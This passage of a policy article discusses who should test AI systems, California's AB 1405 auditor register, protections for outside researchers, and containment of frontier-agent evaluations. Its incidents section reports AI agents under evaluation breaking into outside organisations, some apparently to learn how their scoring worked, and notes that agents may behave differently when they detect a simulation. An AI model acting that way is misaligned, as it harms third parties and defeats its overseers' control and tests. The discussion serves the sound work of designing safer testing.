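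Government testers don't depend on the developer for their income, and some can work with classified information. Ee and colleagues consider this especially important for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, where a private firm may not be allowed to know which answers are dangerous. But institutes such as AISI rely on developers' cooperation for access to AI systems, and a government that wants its national AI companies to succeed may not be wholly independent of them.

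Independent researchers, such as academics and volunteer security testers, have the least to lose by publishing bad results, but they also have the least access and money. An ordinary paid account may limit how many messages they can send, and it won't let them fine-tune the model or compare different versions. Ee and colleagues therefore recommend special research access, with security measures to keep the model's parameters from leaking.

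Ee and colleagues suggest minimum standards for the time, money and computing power that developers give to testers, but acknowledge that developers' funding may compromise the testers' independence. Governments could pay for some of the testing or supply the computing power instead. A levy on developers, which a regulator would distribute to testers, might also protect that independence without using general taxes.

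Developers could sensibly do the early testing, government the tests involving weapons, and paid firms the routine product tests, with independent researchers free to check any of these tests. For the bank, the main choice is between its own staff and a paid firm. Its staff know the account system better, so the bank could have them do most of the work and bring in outsiders every few years, much as EU banks already do for their other security tests.

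### California's register of auditors

California has begun to regulate the people who check AI companies. CIO Dive reports that on 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law on independent organisations that verify AI systems and another, AB 1405, that creates a register of AI auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the register must open by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering.

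The law deals with several of the conflicts that worry Ee and colleagues. An auditor can't have a financial or business relationship with the company that could reasonably impair its independence, or evaluate its own work. It can't assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, had a major role at the company in the subject being audited. Auditors can't look for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version would have barred them from taking one for a year afterwards, but the legislature dropped that rule.

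The audit team must have the necessary skills between them, and the auditor must keep its records for at least ten years. Its report must describe any important gaps in the evidence or access it had. This last requirement is valuable because it lets readers distinguish a clean result from a thorough test from one issued after the auditor was refused access to the model.

Still, AB 1405 won't do much by itself to increase adversarial testing. The law covers audits that assess the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could, without sending the assistant a single hostile message, check that the bank had a testing procedure and followed it. A red team that attacks the assistant but doesn't assess legal compliance may not need to register. Auditors can still accept reasonable payment from the company they audit, and the law requires them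 to give the report to that company, not to the public.

To register, auditors have to describe their methods and list any certifications, but the law doesn't require them to pass an exam, as doctors must to get a medical licence. California must state that registration is not an endorsement. Accountants can meet the law's independence and competence requirements by following their own professional rules, even though those rules were written for a different subject.

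The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, based on a July 2025 draft. Opponents, including the California Chamber of Commerce, called the bill premature because AI auditing lacked qualified people and accepted standards. The law now leaves more than two years for both to develop. It should also produce the first official count of AI auditors in a large market, though that count won't show how many of them can run a good attack.

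### Protection for outside researchers

A researcher who tries to make the bank's assistant reveal a balance may be breaking the bank's terms of use, and perhaps a computer crime law. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal computer crime law. But the policy covers people looking for security flaws, and may not protect those testing for discrimination or dangerous advice.

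The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing her account. Losing the account can end the project of someone who studies one company's model. Researchers also have reason to fear that a company will tolerate friendly critics and close the accounts of others.

A law could protect researchers who use their own or test accounts, avoid real customers' data as far as possible, and report serious faults privately before publishing. In return, the company would promise not to sue them or block their access for testing within those rules. The bank could, at very little cost, supply two fictional customers so that a researcher could prove that the assistant leaks balances without seeing a real customer's balance. The protection would need clear limits, or a thief who was caught might claim to be a researcher.

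### When the test does the damage

In 2026, AI agents being evaluated at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached the systems of real organisations. These incidents changed the argument about testing because the harm came from tests of whether the agents were dangerous.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a cyber evaluation. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently to learn how the evaluation scored them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI determined only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The company later paused part of its model training for two weeks.

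On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency reported that harmful software from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. An unsafe test can therefore reduce later testing, including by outsiders.

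One response is to run fewer of these tests, in better-protected places. Each additional tester running a powerful agent with its filters off adds another chance for a mistake. A broad law might lead hundreds of small firms to run such agents, though few of them could build an isolated network or monitor it overnight. Governments could instead restrict the most dangerous tests to a handful of facilities, as they do for work with the most dangerous pathogens.

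However, the incidents happened at some of the richest and most experienced companies in the field, so limiting tests to such companies would not have prevented them. In the OpenAI case, the victim noticed the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were involved, which suggests that monitoring failed as well as containment. The incidents support applying the same rules to every tester, including the developers. The rules could require an outside check of the isolation before a test begins, a written list of permitted targets, live monitoring with a way to stop the agents, and prompt warning to anyone affected.

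If every tester had to meet the standard for testing a frontier cyber agent, university groups and small firms would probably stop testing, leaving large developers to test their own systems. The rules should therefore depend on what the system could do if it escaped the test. The bank's classifier only produces a credit score, so testing a copy of it can't lead to a break-in at another company. An agent that can write software and use the internet needs strict isolation, whoever tests it.

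Most of the systems that a broad testing duty would add are safe to test, so the incidents are a weak argument against one. They are a much stronger argument for controlling tests of frontier agents, and even a narrow duty would require those tests. It may be best to test those agents at a few approved facilities working under common rules, provided that independent testers can use them too.

Better containment can also make the results less useful, because an agent may behave differently if it detects a simulation. This was the main doubt about AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra. To learn how an agent would behave with real targets, testers have to build a convincing simulation, which takes more money and skill than disconnecting the system from the network.

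### What the first mandatory audits could settle

Much of this disagreement is about quantities that nobody has published. The first mandatory audits could supply them, perhaps starting with those required by Illinois's SB 315. For each audit, the regulator would need to publish the price, the person-days it took, the auditor's access, and any harm the test caused. It would also need to publish how many serious faults the auditor found that the company had missed, and how many of them the company then fixed.

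The same information about ordinary high-risk systems would allow a fair comparison. If ten days of testing regularly found serious faults in systems like the bank's classifier, about €44,000 per system would look like good value. If auditors mostly found missing paperwork, regulators could spend the money better on other checks or on frontier models. A trial with a few hundred systems, chosen at random from several sectors, would show which is the case long before a full duty began.

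Regulators would have to plan for this now. AB 1405 doesn't require auditors to publish their reports, and companies have good reasons to keep the details of unrepaired faults private. Regulators could publish the costs and totals straight away and the details later.
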